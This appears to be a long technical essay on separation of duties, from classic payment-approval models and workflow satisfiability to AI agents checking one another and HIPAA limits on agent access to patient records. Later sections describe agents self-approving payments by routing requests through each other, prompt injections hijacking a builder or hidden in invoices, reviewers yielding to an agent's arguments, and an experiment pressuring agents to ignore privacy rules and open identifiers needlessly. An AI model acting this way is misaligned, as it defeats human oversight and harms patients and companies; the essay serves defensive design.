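Withdrawing an agent's authority inside a computer system may not end the company's legal responsibility. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a company that has presented an agent as authorized can remain bound to someone who deals with the agent in good faith and hasn't heard about the withdrawal. The company should therefore update its own records and also tell its suppliers and bank.

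### A patient record

The commit point for a patient record is just before the tool returns the text to the agent. Checking consent later, when the agent writes a letter, can't undo that disclosure. Santos-Grueiro excludes information a system has already disclosed, and Zhu and Wang exclude erasing information someone has already seen. A verifier could correctly declare the referral agent's authority quiescent while the agent still had twelve patient records in its context.

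The hospital therefore needs the consent check before each read and a final check before the letter goes out. The final check confirms that the clinician hasn't withdrawn the signature, that the text and the specialist are the ones the clinician approved, and that nobody has corrected a test result quoted in the letter.

A hospital can't undo the disclosure of a diagnosis to a specialist, whereas a bank can sometimes recover a mistaken payment with a second transfer. The hospital can, however, hold routine letters in an outbox for ten minutes and make the final check at the end of the wait. This moves the commit point later, giving a patient who changes their mind or a clinician who spots an error time to stop the letter. Urgent referrals could skip the wait.

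## Separation of duties in payment approval

A commit-time check can confirm that a finance manager's approval is still in force and covers the right bank account. If the same manager made up the invoice, the payment passes the check and the money is gone. Companies guard against this by dividing a payment among several people. A $40,000 supplier payment might take four steps:

1. Prepare: someone enters the invoice, the supplier and the amount.
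2. Approve: someone compares the invoice with the purchase order and agrees to pay.
3. Release: someone instructs the bank to send the money.
4. Reconcile: someone later compares the bank statement with the company's books.

An employee who can both prepare and approve payments could pay a fictitious supplier, and one who can both release and reconcile them could send money to any account and mark the entry as correct.

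### Two keys and two kinds of consistency

Saltzer and Schroeder included a related idea, "separation of privilege", among their design principles. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. They credit Roger Needham with applying this to computers in 1973, and their examples are safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only on correct commands from two people. The principle covers any two conditions, so one employee with a password and a code from their phone satisfies it. Separation of duties is stricter because it requires two different people.

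David Clark and David Wilson made separation of duties a central part of commercial security in their 1987 paper *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Their model requires well-formed transactions, which means employees can change the books only through approved programs that keep the books consistent, such as one that matches every debit with a credit. The model also specifies which employee may run which program on which data, and it bars whoever certifies a program from running it.

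Well-formed transactions can't guarantee that the books are accurate. A computer can confirm that an invoice matches an order, but it can't check whether the boxes arrived. Clark and Wilson propose having different people order the goods, check the invoice, count the boxes and authorize the payment. A false record then conflicts with what someone else saw, unless that person is part of the fraud.

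### A payment that carries its own history

A paper payment form collects signatures as it moves between desks, so each person can see who signed before them. *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties* (Sandhu, 1988) copies this arrangement in software. Each payment carries an expression that lists the steps and the role that may perform each one. When someone completes a step, their name replaces the role.

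Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, gives the example of a check that a clerk prepares, a supervisor approves and a clerk issues:

| Stage | Expression |
|---|---|
| New check | prepare • clerk; approve • supervisor; issue • clerk |
| Tom has prepared it | prepare • Tom; approve • supervisor; issue • clerk |
| Dick has approved it | prepare • Tom; approve • Dick; issue • clerk |
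| Harry has issued it | prepare • Tom; approve • Dick; issue • Harry |

All the names must differ. The system blocks Tom from issuing the check he prepared, but he can still issue checks that other clerks prepared. Researchers call this dynamic separation of duties, because what Tom may do depends on what he has already done. Clark and Wilson thought this kind of separation was so difficult that it should be optional. Sandhu disagreed, since a payment has at most about a dozen steps and its whole history fits in one database record.

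Unlike a payment, a bank account may collect thousands of entries, and no company has enough clerks to require a different one for each. Sandhu therefore lets software change an account only as a side effect of a step on a payment, where the full rule applies. The account keeps a short history that includes who opened it, so the system can stop a clerk from approving checks drawn on an account he created. A company could use the same method to stop whoever added a supplier from approving payments to that supplier.

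Sandhu also tried to keep the rules from interfering with ordinary work. A supervisor can prepare a check while a clerk is at lunch, but then can't approve it. If no other supervisor is around, a returning clerk can be recorded as the preparer without re-entering anything, and the original supervisor can then approve the check. This seems unwise for payments because, unless the clerk rechecks the details, the same person has prepared and approved the check while the record shows two people.

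When programs make the decisions, Sandhu applies separation of duties to the programmers. He proposes separate programs to prepare, approve and issue a check, with no programmer able to modify all three. Others had argued that one program could just as well do all three steps, as long as its programmer didn't also use it.

### Roles that exclude each other

A company can avoid checking each payment's history by never letting anyone hold two conflicting roles, which is called static exclusion. Sybase, for example, documents a database in which an administrator can prevent anyone from holding both the "payment_requestor" and "payment_approver" roles. A looser setting in the same product lets one person hold two roles, such as "senior_auditor" and "equipment_buyer", but not activate both at once.

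The main standard for role-based access control misleadingly calls the looser setting "dynamic separation of duty". Li, Tripunitara and Bizri (2007) point out in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* that it doesn't separate duties. An employee can log in as a requestor, prepare a payment and log out, then log in as an approver and approve it. The setting is still useful for least privilege, because it limits the damage a mistake in one session can do.

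Static exclusion can also fail when an employee changes roles. Suppose an employee prepares a payment on Monday and moves to the approver role on Tuesday. The employee has never held both roles at the same time, but can now approve Monday's payment. Li and colleagues suggest clearing unfinished payments before a role change or keeping a history of those payments. A company that needs histories for these cases might as well check the history of every payment.

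### "At least three people" is a policy, and exclusive roles are a mechanism

Companies often treat role exclusion as if it were the goal. Li and colleagues separate the two. They write the policy as

ssod⟨{p₁, …, pₙ}, k⟩

which means that no group of fewer than k people may hold all n permissions between them. The mechanism is a constraint of the form

smer⟨{r₁, …, rₘ}, t⟩

which means that nobody may hold t or more of the m listed roles.

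Suppose a company wants every payment to require at least three people, so its policy is ssod⟨{prepare, approve, release, reconcile}, 3⟩. It has four roles with one permission each: Clerk prepares, Manager approves, Treasurer releases and Bookkeeper reconciles. It makes Clerk and Manager mutually exclusive, and also Treasurer and Bookkeeper, to prevent the two frauds described at the start. But one employee can still be Clerk and Treasurer while another is Manager and Bookkeeper, so two people can complete a payment. The company can fix this by also barring anyone from holding more than one of the Clerk, Manager and Treasurer roles, since those three roles then need three people.

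The fix can fail later even if no one breaks an exclusion. Suppose an administrator gives Bookkeepers permission to approve payments during the summer holidays. Someone who is both Clerk and Bookkeeper can then prepare, approve and reconcile a payment, and needs only a Treasurer to release it.

The company therefore has three things to check, and Li and colleagues worked out how hard each one is:

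| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does anyone hold roles that exclude each other? | Easy |
| Can fewer than k of the current employees complete the task? | coNP-complete, but manageable when k is small |
| Do the exclusions enforce the policy, whoever gets which role? | coNP-complete |

One counterexample is enough to quickly refute a false claim of this kind. But no known algorithm can quickly confirm every true one, and the worst cases can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. The last question is this hard even when each exclusion covers just two roles and the policy only forbids any one person from holding all the permissions.

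Map coloring shows where the difficulty comes from. Draw a dot for each role and a line between any two roles that exclude each other, then give each employee a color. Assigning roles to employees is now the same as coloring the dots so that no line joins two dots of the same color. If each role has one permission, three employees can complete the task exactly when three colors are enough. Deciding whether three colors are enough is a famously hard problem, so it is also hard to verify that a task needs at least four people. (Two colors are easy to check, which is why the three-person policy above caused no trouble.)

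Li and colleagues say the result "casts doubts" on a method that researchers had used for years without question. I'm less worried about a four-step payment, because a user could hold only 15 combinations of four permissions. Even at the European bank they cite, with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles, software can sort the staff into 15 groups and check those. For larger tasks, Li and colleagues translate the question into a standard logic problem that existing solvers usually handle well. The company has to repeat that check only when it changes what the roles permit, not whenever it hires someone. They also show how to generate suitable exclusions from the policy.

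Newer attribute-based systems have the same problem. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) found that realistic examples of mutually exclusive attributes made their safety-checking algorithm perform close to its worst case.

### Can three employees complete the payment?

Strict rules can also make a payment impossible by leaving nobody who can finish the work without violating the policy. *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (dos Santos and Ranise, 2017) describes this as a side effect of the controls that prevent fraud. The workflow satisfiability problem is to determine whether this happens in a given workflow.

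*On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (Crampton, Gutin and Yeo, 2012) defines the workflow satisfiability problem using a set of steps S, a set of users U, a list A of who may perform which step, and a set of constraints C. A plan π assigns a user to every step. It is valid if A allows every assignment and the plan satisfies every constraint in C, such as π(prepare) ≠ π(approve). The problem is to find a valid plan or show that none exists.

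Suppose a small company has three employees with these permissions:

| | Prepare | Approve | Release | Reconcile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chloe | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Three different people must prepare, approve and release the payment, and whoever releases it can't reconcile it.

If Ana prepares the payment, she can't release it, so Chloe must. Chloe then can't approve it, so Ben must. Either Ana or Ben can reconcile it. If Ben prepares it instead, Chloe has to approve it, Ana has to release it and Ben has to reconcile it. There are 3⁴ = 81 ways to assign three people to four steps, and only these three are valid:

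| Prepare | Approve | Release | Reconcile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | Chloe | Ana |
| Ana | Ben | Chloe | Ben |
| Ben | Chloe | Ana | Ben |

If the company also wanted to stop people from reconciling payments they had prepared, only the plan in the middle row would be left.

The order in which people volunteer matters too. Suppose Ana prepares the payment and Chloe, who is free, approves it. Chloe has permission to approve it and no constraint forbids her, but then nobody can release the payment, because Ana prepared it and Chloe approved it. To avoid this, the software has to look ahead and refuse Chloe's approval. In the method Crampton and colleagues describe, the system treats the completed steps as fixed and solves the problem again each time someone asks to perform a step.

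### How hard the problem gets

Trying every plan takes nᵏ attempts for n users and k steps, or 10³⁰ for 1,000 employees and ten steps. Wang and Li (2007), in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, proved that deciding whether a valid plan exists is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case. The problem is hard even if the only constraints are that certain pairs of steps need different people, because graph coloring can again be reduced to it.

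Wang and Li noticed, however, that workflows usually have few steps, even in companies with many employees. They showed that if the constraints require only that steps be done by the same person or by different people, the exponential part of the running time depends only on the number of steps. Computer scientists call such problems fixed-parameter tractable. Doubling the number of employees therefore makes the check only somewhat slower. The result doesn't extend to constraints based on arbitrary relationships between users, such as "these two have no conflict of interest".

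Crampton and colleagues found a faster method that, for "different people" constraints on k steps, cuts the exponential factor in the running time from kᵏ⁺¹ in Wang and Li's algorithm to 2ᵏ, ignoring smaller factors. With ten steps, the factor drops from 100 billion to 1,024. They also showed that no algorithm is likely to avoid a running time that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even with only two users.

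Their method first lists the sets of steps that one person could perform without violating a constraint. For the supplier payment, the only such sets with more than one step are {prepare, reconcile} and {approve, reconcile}. The method then looks for a way to divide all the steps into permitted sets and give each set to a different employee who may perform it. Both pairs include the reconcile step, so only one pair can be used. The other two of the four steps must then go to two more people, so the payment needs at least three.

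This method works when the system can test each person's steps separately. It can't test "at least three people must take part" this way, because that rule concerns the whole group. Crampton and colleagues suggest a substitute rule that guarantees at least t people across s steps by letting nobody perform more than (s − 1)/(t − 1) of them. For three people and four steps, the limit is 1.5, so nobody may perform more than one step. The company would then need four people instead of the three its policy requires, and Ana, Ben and Chloe could never complete a payment by themselves.

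*On the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with Class-Independent Constraints* (Crampton, Gagarin and colleagues, 2015) extends the earlier positive results to constraints based on groups of users, such as a rule that the preparer and the approver must come from different departments.

### When someone is away

Preparing, approving and releasing a payment each require a different person, so if any one of the three employees is away, the company can't pay its supplier, even if the other two are given every permission.

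Hiring a fourth person would. Suppose Dev joins and may only release payments:

| Away | Prepare | Approve | Release | Reconcile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Ben |
| Ben | Ana | Chloe | Dev | Ana |
| Chloe | Ana | Ben | Dev | Ana |

Wang and Li call a workflow resilient if people can still complete it when a certain number of users are missing. They distinguish three versions. Under static resiliency, those users are missing from the start. Under decremental resiliency, users can also leave partway through and not come back. Under dynamic resiliency, they can come and go between steps.

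It is harder to plan for someone leaving after a payment is already in progress. If Ana prepares the payment, Chloe approves it and Dev then goes home sick, nobody can release it. If Ben had approved it instead, Chloe could release it in Dev's place. So when Ana prepares a payment, the software should send it to Ben for approval whenever he's available, even if Chloe could approve it sooner.

### Lending a role to a friend

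Many companies deal with absences by letting employees delegate their roles. Long before AI agents began passing work to one another, Wang, Li and Chen (2008) showed in *On the Security of Delegation in Access Control Systems* that such delegation can defeat separation of duties.

In their example, two different treasurers must prepare and approve a check, and a treasurer who falls ill may transfer the role to a clerk. The same trick works on the supplier payment. Ben may prepare or approve a payment, but not both. His friend Omar, who works in sales, has no payment permissions. They want to pay $40,000 to a company that Omar owns:

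1. Ben says he is ill and transfers his role to Omar.
2. Omar prepares the payment.
3. Ben takes his role back.
4. Ben approves the payment.

The system has recorded two different people, so the constraint is satisfied, and Chloe releases the payment in good faith.

Separation of duties never protected a company against collusion between the people it relied on. Even without delegation, Ana and Ben could have prepared and approved the fake payment together if Ana had been dishonest. Delegation lets Ben collude with anyone who can receive his role, even if that person doesn't already have the right permission.

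Wang and colleagues define security so as to exclude this kind of gain. For every task t and every group of users U:

can_complete(t, U, U, γ) ⇒ can_complete(t, U, ∅, γ)

Here γ is the set of permissions at the start, and the third entry in the brackets shows who may delegate. Any group that can complete a task by delegating among themselves must also be able to complete it without delegation. Ben and Omar fail this test when the task is to get a payment prepared and approved, because at the start Omar could do neither step and Ben couldn't do both.

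Keeping a history doesn't prevent the attack, since the history correctly shows Omar and then Ben. Wang and colleagues contrast this with an earlier attack by Schaad, which works only on systems without histories. In Schaad's attack, a user lends out one of two conflicting permissions, uses the other, and then swaps them, so the user never appears to hold both at once. Schaad's *Detecting Conflicts in a Role-based Delegation Model* uses the programming language Prolog to detect conflicts between delegations and separation-of-duties rules.

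### Three remedies, and one they would allow

Wang and colleagues propose three defenses. The simplest is to restrict who can receive a role, for example by barring sales staff from receiving Ben's. This requires no new software, but it also blocks harmless delegations, because the system can't predict how Omar will use the role.

A less restrictive defense is to wait until the work is finished and then identify everyone who took part, including anyone who delegated a role. The system then solves the workflow satisfiability problem to determine whether that group could have completed the work without delegation, using the permissions they had at the start. If not, it cancels the result. For a payment, the company should run this check before the commit point, after the payment is approved but before it is released.

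Wang and colleagues prefer a defense that records whose authority each person used. Omar prepares the payment with Ben's role, so the system treats Ben as the source of that step. When Ben tries to approve the payment, the system refuses because the same person would be the source of both steps. This defense needs almost no extra computation, and they prove that it meets their definition of security.

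But it lets people approve their own work, which a payment department should not allow. Suppose Ben really is away and lends Ana his permission to approve. Ana prepares a payment on her own authority and approves it on Ben's. The system accepts the approval because the two permissions come from different people. Wang and colleagues are comfortable with a similar case because the two people could have completed the work together anyway, but here Ben never saw the invoice.

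They offer a stricter option, the Type-2 constraint, which compares the people who performed the steps as well as the sources of their authority:

| | Prepared by | Approved by | Type-1: sources only | Type-2: sources and performers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben lends his role to Omar | Omar, for Ben | Ben | Refused | Refused |
| Ben lends his approval to Ana | Ana | Ana, for Ben | Allowed | Refused |

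Type-1 constraints make sense when the company is dividing authority. Approval is also supposed to ensure that a second reviewer checks the invoice, so payments need Type-2 constraints. However, Ben's absence then stops the payment again, and the company has to hire Dev after all.

### What two names in a log are supposed to mean

All of these mechanisms compare names. Requiring two different names prevents fraud only if four other conditions hold. The names must belong to different people, or one person could both prepare and approve a payment. Each person needs separate credentials, because a preparer who knows the approver's password can approve their own payment. The approver has to judge each payment independently instead of approving whatever arrives. And each person should be personally liable, so that they have something to lose if they help the other commit fraud.

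US law requires some of these more clearly than others, and it treats public companies and federal agencies differently:

| Assumption | Public companies | Federal agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct people | No statute sets a number; the control framework that most companies use calls for divided duties | Federal internal-control standards call for dividing key duties among different people |
| Separate credentials | Not spelled out, though access to assets must follow management's authorization | Federal security standards require a unique identity for each user |
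| Independent judgment | No direct test | No direct test, but the official who certifies a payment answers for its accuracy |
| Personal liability | Top executives certify the company's reports; knowingly evading the controls is illegal for anyone | The certifying official may have to repay an improper payment |

The company rules come mainly from the Securities Exchange Act and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Exchange Act requires "reasonable assurances" that transactions follow management's authorization. It also requires companies to compare their records with their actual assets at reasonable intervals, which is the reconciliation step. Sarbanes-Oxley requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year. Neither act explicitly requires two people to approve a payment. The usual framework, from a private body called COSO, allows other controls where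 dividing duties isn't practical. Ana, Ben and Chloe's company could therefore let one person do two conflicting steps if an owner reviewed every bank statement.

Federal law comes closer to requiring the four-step payment. A disbursing official can generally pay only on a voucher that an authorized official has certified, and the certifying official is personally responsible for the facts in it. That responsibility gives the certifying official a strong reason to read the voucher, but the certification doesn't prove that they did. A company or agency could test whether its approvers exercise judgment by putting a few false invoices in the queue and counting how many they catch.

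## One AI agent checking another's payment

A company could split the steps of a payment among different AI agents instead of different employees. Microsoft's Cloud Adoption Framework page *Single agent or multiple agents* recommends separate agents where a process crosses a compliance boundary. It gives the example of financial services, which "often require one agent to prepare transactions while another validates them".

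FINOS, an industry body for open-source software in finance, gives similar advice. Under its *Agent Authority Least Privilege Framework*, no single agent may complete a high-risk process from start to finish. Approval should involve "multiple agents of different types", and a person must approve anything above a set level of risk. The example types, such as compliance agents and trading agents, differ in what they may access, so two agents of different types could run on the same language model.

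### What separates two agents

Suppose the company splits its payments agent into a preparer and a checker. There are at least six things the two might still share:

| Shared | What can go wrong | How to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The log can't show which agent acted | Register each agent under its own name |
| Credentials | The preparer can approve its own payment | Issue one credential that can only prepare and another that can only approve |
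| Model | Both agents miss the same bad invoices | Use different models, and test them on the same invoices |
| Prompt | Both agents follow the same mistaken instruction | Have different people write the two prompts |
| Input data | One false document misleads both agents | Let the checker fetch the order and delivery record itself |
| Person answerable | One manager can change both agents | Name a different owner for each |

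A company can easily give the preparing and checking agents separate identities but let them share everything else. According to Microsoft's guidance on agent identities, agents that work in sequence typically share a codebase and a runtime environment. If they also share a token for the banking system, the bank can't distinguish a payment the checker approved from one the preparer sent by itself. Microsoft advises companies to record every agent's owner and access scope in a single inventory, which would at least let them see when one manager owns both agents.

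Microsoft also warns against assuming that each role needs its own agent, since one agent can often plan, review and execute by switching personas. That advice is for processes that don't cross a compliance boundary. In a payments department, an agent that switched personas would be checking its own payments, with only the prompts kept separate.

### How approval turns into self-approval

Even with separate credentials, the two agents may be able to send each other requests. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, quotes an industry analysis which points out that a person can't approve their own request, but agents can "by routing through each other". With the payments agents, it might happen like this:

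1. The preparer drafts a $40,000 payment and asks the checker to approve it.
2. The checker can't find the purchase order, so it asks the preparer whether the invoice matches.
3. The preparer replies that it does.
4. The checker approves the payment.

The log contains two names and two valid credentials, but only the preparer compared the invoice with anything. Wang and colleagues proposed a stricter rule for employees who lend out their roles, but it wouldn't catch this because neither agent lent the other any authority. The preparer could get the same result by starting its own checker and writing the checker's instructions.

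The company can prevent this by controlling what reaches the checker. Ordinary software should start the checker, give it the draft payment and let it read the purchase order from the ordering system. The checker shouldn't be able to message the preparer. If the checker can't find the order, the payment should go to a person.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

A second model is useful only if it catches what the first one missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

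Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their makers and architectures differed. When one model was used to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better, on 400 pairs with known labels. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors, and the models erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

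Buying from a second supplier may therefore add little. In the same study, frontier models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models. Other research does find a benefit. *SynthAVE* (2026), which tested 21 configurations of judges of product data, measured correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

The case against using the same model for both agents is stronger. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. Each model checked wrong answers from all six, in a fresh session and without knowing which model had produced them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. At those ratios, a checker that accepts 20% of another model's wrong answers would accept between 37% and 68% of its own.

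*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tests an arrangement closer to a preparer and a checker. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 of the 150 errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 and still missed 65. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. A cheaper model from another company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

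### How many bad payments pass

The following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose a company receives 1,000 bad invoices in a year, and the preparer misses 8% of them. It therefore prepares 80 bad payments, which go to the checker. If p and q are the shares that the preparer and the checker miss, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

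With independent errors, ρ is zero and the formula reduces to pq. The other values below come from Hossain and colleagues, whose models were judging answers and not invoices:

| Checker | Misses alone | ρ | Bad payments that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, independent errors | 8% | 0 | 6 |
| Strong model, similar errors | 8% | 0.56 | 48 |
| Weak model, dissimilar errors | 34% | 0.07 | 36 |

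Because the two models tend to miss the same bad invoices, about 42 more bad payments get through than if their errors were independent. An ordinary test of the checker wouldn't reveal this, because the checker would catch 92% of all 1,000 bad invoices. In use, it receives only the 80 that a similar model has already missed, and it catches about 40% of those.

The weak model lets fewer bad payments through than the strong one with similar errors, but it could still be a poor checker. If it wrongly rejected 34% of good payments, it would hold up 3,400 of every 10,000 good ones.

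Adding checkers helps less than one would expect. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives an example in which half of all answers start out wrong and each check passes 30% of the wrong ones. After five independent checks, 0.24% of the answers that passed would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between the checks, 4.7% would be wrong, about 20 times as many. The errors left after the first check are the ones this kind of checker tends to miss, so the next check catches a smaller share of them. If the checker misses 20 of the 80 bad payments every time, those 20 will pass however many copies of it the company runs.

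Researchers express this loss as a number of effective votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time.

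These figures are averages over ordinary test questions, but a fraudster designs invoices to get past the agents. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a good average can hide systematic failures, which whoever submits the claims can exploit. Once a fraudster finds an invoice that passes both agents, they can send more like it.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) discusses an engineering standard that requires a checker to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Two organizations can meet all of those requirements and still share blind spots because they license the same model. A company should therefore test the two agents together. The false-invoice test for human approvers works here too, if the company counts how many false invoices pass both agents.

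### Separating powers by construction

Besides improving agents' judgment, a company can protect itself by limiting what each agent is able to do. For example, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, describe software for running agents in which whoever writes something that will have an effect can't also authorize it. They compare this to operating systems in which a program can write to a piece of memory or run code from it, but not both.

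In one L3M design, a builder agent writes and compiles a program but has no permission to run the result. A runner agent can run it but can't change it. The runner receives the program with a digital fingerprint of its exact contents. If a prompt injection takes over the builder, it may produce harmful code, but nobody runs that code without the hand-off. (Compiling can itself run code, so the builder also needs a sandbox.)

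A similar rule applies when the approver is a person. An agent may edit a file of build commands, but only a person can approve it, and any later edit cancels the approval. This ties the approval to the file's exact content, a binding that commit-time checks also rely on.

The preparer could write a payment file but not approve or send it. The checker could approve the file's fingerprint but not edit the file. Ordinary software would hold the bank credential and send only files whose fingerprints the checker had approved.

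This arrangement stops a hijacked preparer from paying anyone by itself. It doesn't help if the checker approves a bad payment, and an instruction hidden in an invoice could hijack both agents if both read it. L3M has a partial defense in which a separate model with no permissions reads the untrusted document and can answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear". The checker would receive that one word. But a false "yes" could still release money, a weakness of yes-or-no answers that Zhou and Zhang pointed out.

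Eisenach and colleagues proved several of L3M's rules in Lean, including that no agent can grant itself permissions. The proofs cover what an agent can do but not whether its decisions are right. Many of the two-agent designs are optional, and an administrator can undo the separation by giving one agent both sets of permissions.

In a test of a four-role design, Jing found that 7.7% of harmful actions succeeded, down from 98.3%, while the system refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks.

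### A rule, a second model or a person

A fixed rule is the best checker for anything that software can look up, such as whether an account number is on the approved supplier list, because its errors are unrelated to a language model's blind spots. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that check citations, found 30 false citations that two models both missed, and suggests looking such entries up in outside databases. Software should check for fake suppliers in the same way. But a rule can't judge whether a vague invoice for "consulting services" describes work that was actually done.

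A second model can at least compare that invoice with the contract and the emails about the project. L3M's experiments give some idea of how much time and computation review adds. Claude Opus 5 worked on 37 computer tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed each command before it ran. If the reviewer objected, the agent could choose another method, withdraw the command or defend it. Review increased the number of model calls by about 85% and typically took 8.6 seconds per command, with no clear effect on how many tasks the agent completed.

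The reviewer accepted about two-thirds of commands immediately. When it objected and the agent defended the command, the reviewer withdrew its objection about nine times in ten. These figures don't show whether the agent's explanations were good or just persuasive, or how often the reviewer was right. For payments, it would be safer to send objections to a person than to let the agent that prepared the payment argue with the reviewer.

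Unlike AI agents, people can be personally liable for the payments they approve, and their errors are less alike than those of AI models. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on tasks where the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5.

A finance manager with a thousand payment approvals a day would probably stop reading them, like the physicians with 400 referral notices in a morning. At ten minutes each, a thousand careful reviews would take 167 hours. In L3M's tests, the agent and the reviewer still disagreed on only 2.4% of reviewed commands, and the system would ask a person about those. At that rate, the manager would get 24 payments a day and could review them in four hours.

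However, a manager who sees only disagreements will never see the errors both agents share. In the illustration, the 48 bad payments pass because the preparer and checker agree on them. A random 2% sample of agreed payments would include about one of the 48. Sending every payment above a threshold to the manager, as FINOS recommends, would at least catch the large ones if the manager reads them carefully.

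The manager also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agents. Eisenach and colleagues note that a model's stated reason for an action can omit where a value came from. The approval screen should therefore take the supplier, the amount and any recent change to the bank account directly from the company's records and show them next to the original invoice. If it shows only the preparer's summary, the manager can't check the payment itself.

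## Patient records: necessary access, emergency override and audit

Whether an agent needed to open a patient's record depends on its task, so a reviewer can't tell from the record alone. In the United States, the main rules come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its Privacy Rule controls how hospitals, clinics and insurers use and share health information. Its Security Rule covers how they protect electronic records, including who can log in and what activity the system must record.

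### What HIPAA requires of a hospital

Under HIPAA's minimum necessary standard, a hospital must make reasonable efforts to limit its use of health information to what the purpose requires. A billing clerk may need the date and type of an operation but not the surgeon's notes. Where the standard applies, the hospital can't use or share a patient's entire record unless it can justify needing all of it.

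The best-known exemption is for treatment, since a surgeon shouldn't have to argue with a colleague about which test results are strictly necessary. But this exemption is narrower than people often assume. It covers disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, and requests by a provider for treatment. It doesn't cover a hospital's internal use of its own records, even to treat a patient. The referral agent's work is therefore only partly exempt:

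| Step | Does the standard apply? |
|---|---|
| The agent reads the patient's file inside the hospital | Yes |
| The hospital asks the patient's previous doctor for test results | No, because a provider is requesting them for treatment |
| The hospital sends the letter to the specialist | No, because a provider is receiving it for treatment |
| The hospital sends the file to an outside company that runs the language model | Yes, because the company isn't a health care provider |

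For internal use, a hospital must decide which groups of staff need access to which kinds of information, and under what conditions. Hospitals usually build these decisions into roles. For example, a cardiology nurse can open cardiology records, and nobody reviews in advance whether the nurse needs a particular one.

Logs let a hospital check access afterwards. In January 2025, the US health department proposed a stricter Security Rule that would make encryption and multi-factor login mandatory. With or without those changes, a hospital must give each user a unique identity, record activity in systems that hold health information, and review those records regularly. A referral agent that logs in through a shared account would undermine these safeguards. Imprivata (2026), which sells login software to hospitals, warns that six months later nobody may be able to explain what such an account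 was for.

Role-based access suits people better than agents. A nurse with access to 10,000 records opens a few dozen in a shift and usually has a reason for each, while an agent can open hundreds in a morning because one step in its plan was to gather patient information. A hospital may therefore want to check at every tool call whether the task needs the data. HIPAA doesn't require a separate review of each request, so this check would be the hospital's own, stricter rule.

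### An experiment with planted identifiers

Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, tested whether agents would follow such a rule. They generated records for 100 imaginary patients and replaced the names, addresses, social security numbers and other identifiers with planted values called canaries. If a canary appeared in an agent's answer, they knew the agent had retrieved it.

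The agent had three tools. One returned clinical information and another returned laboratory results, both without names or dates. The third, the identity tool, returned ten kinds of identifier at once, including the patient's name and a passport number.

Five of the nine tasks required only clinical facts. Staging kidney disease, for instance, takes laboratory results but no passport number. The other four required an identifier, such as the patient's date of birth, so the agent had to use the identity tool.

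Each trial had two phases. In the first, the model decided which tools to call. In the second, it wrote an answer from the results and couldn't call anything else. If the agent called the identity tool during a clinical task but its answer contained no canary, the researchers counted this as silent access. With N clinical trials, of which n₁₁ had a visible canary and n₁₀ were silent, the two main measures are:

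- unnecessary access = (n₁₀ + n₁₁) / N
- silent access = n₁₀ / N

The researchers varied the written policy in the system prompt:

| Level | What the prompt told the agent |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gather all available information with every tool |
| 1 | Act as a diagnostic assistant, with no rule about identifiers |
| 2 | Access identifiers only when strictly necessary |
| 3 | Follow an institutional policy, based on the minimum necessary standard, that restricts the identity tool |

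Level 0 is a worst case that no hospital would choose as policy. Even at level 1, the agent had some warning, because the identity tool was always described as restricted.

The user's message also varied between trials. It was either a plain request or a request with one of six kinds of pressure added. The user posed as a senior medical auditor, demanded a particular data format, declared an emergency, told the agent to ignore privacy constraints, told it to pull up the full chart first, or claimed that a revised protocol had approved every tool.

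The clinical tasks used all seven messages and the identifier tasks used five, giving 22,000 trials for each model and set of wordings. Three models completed the trials with five sets of wordings and two with only one, for a total of 374,000 trials.

### How often the agents looked

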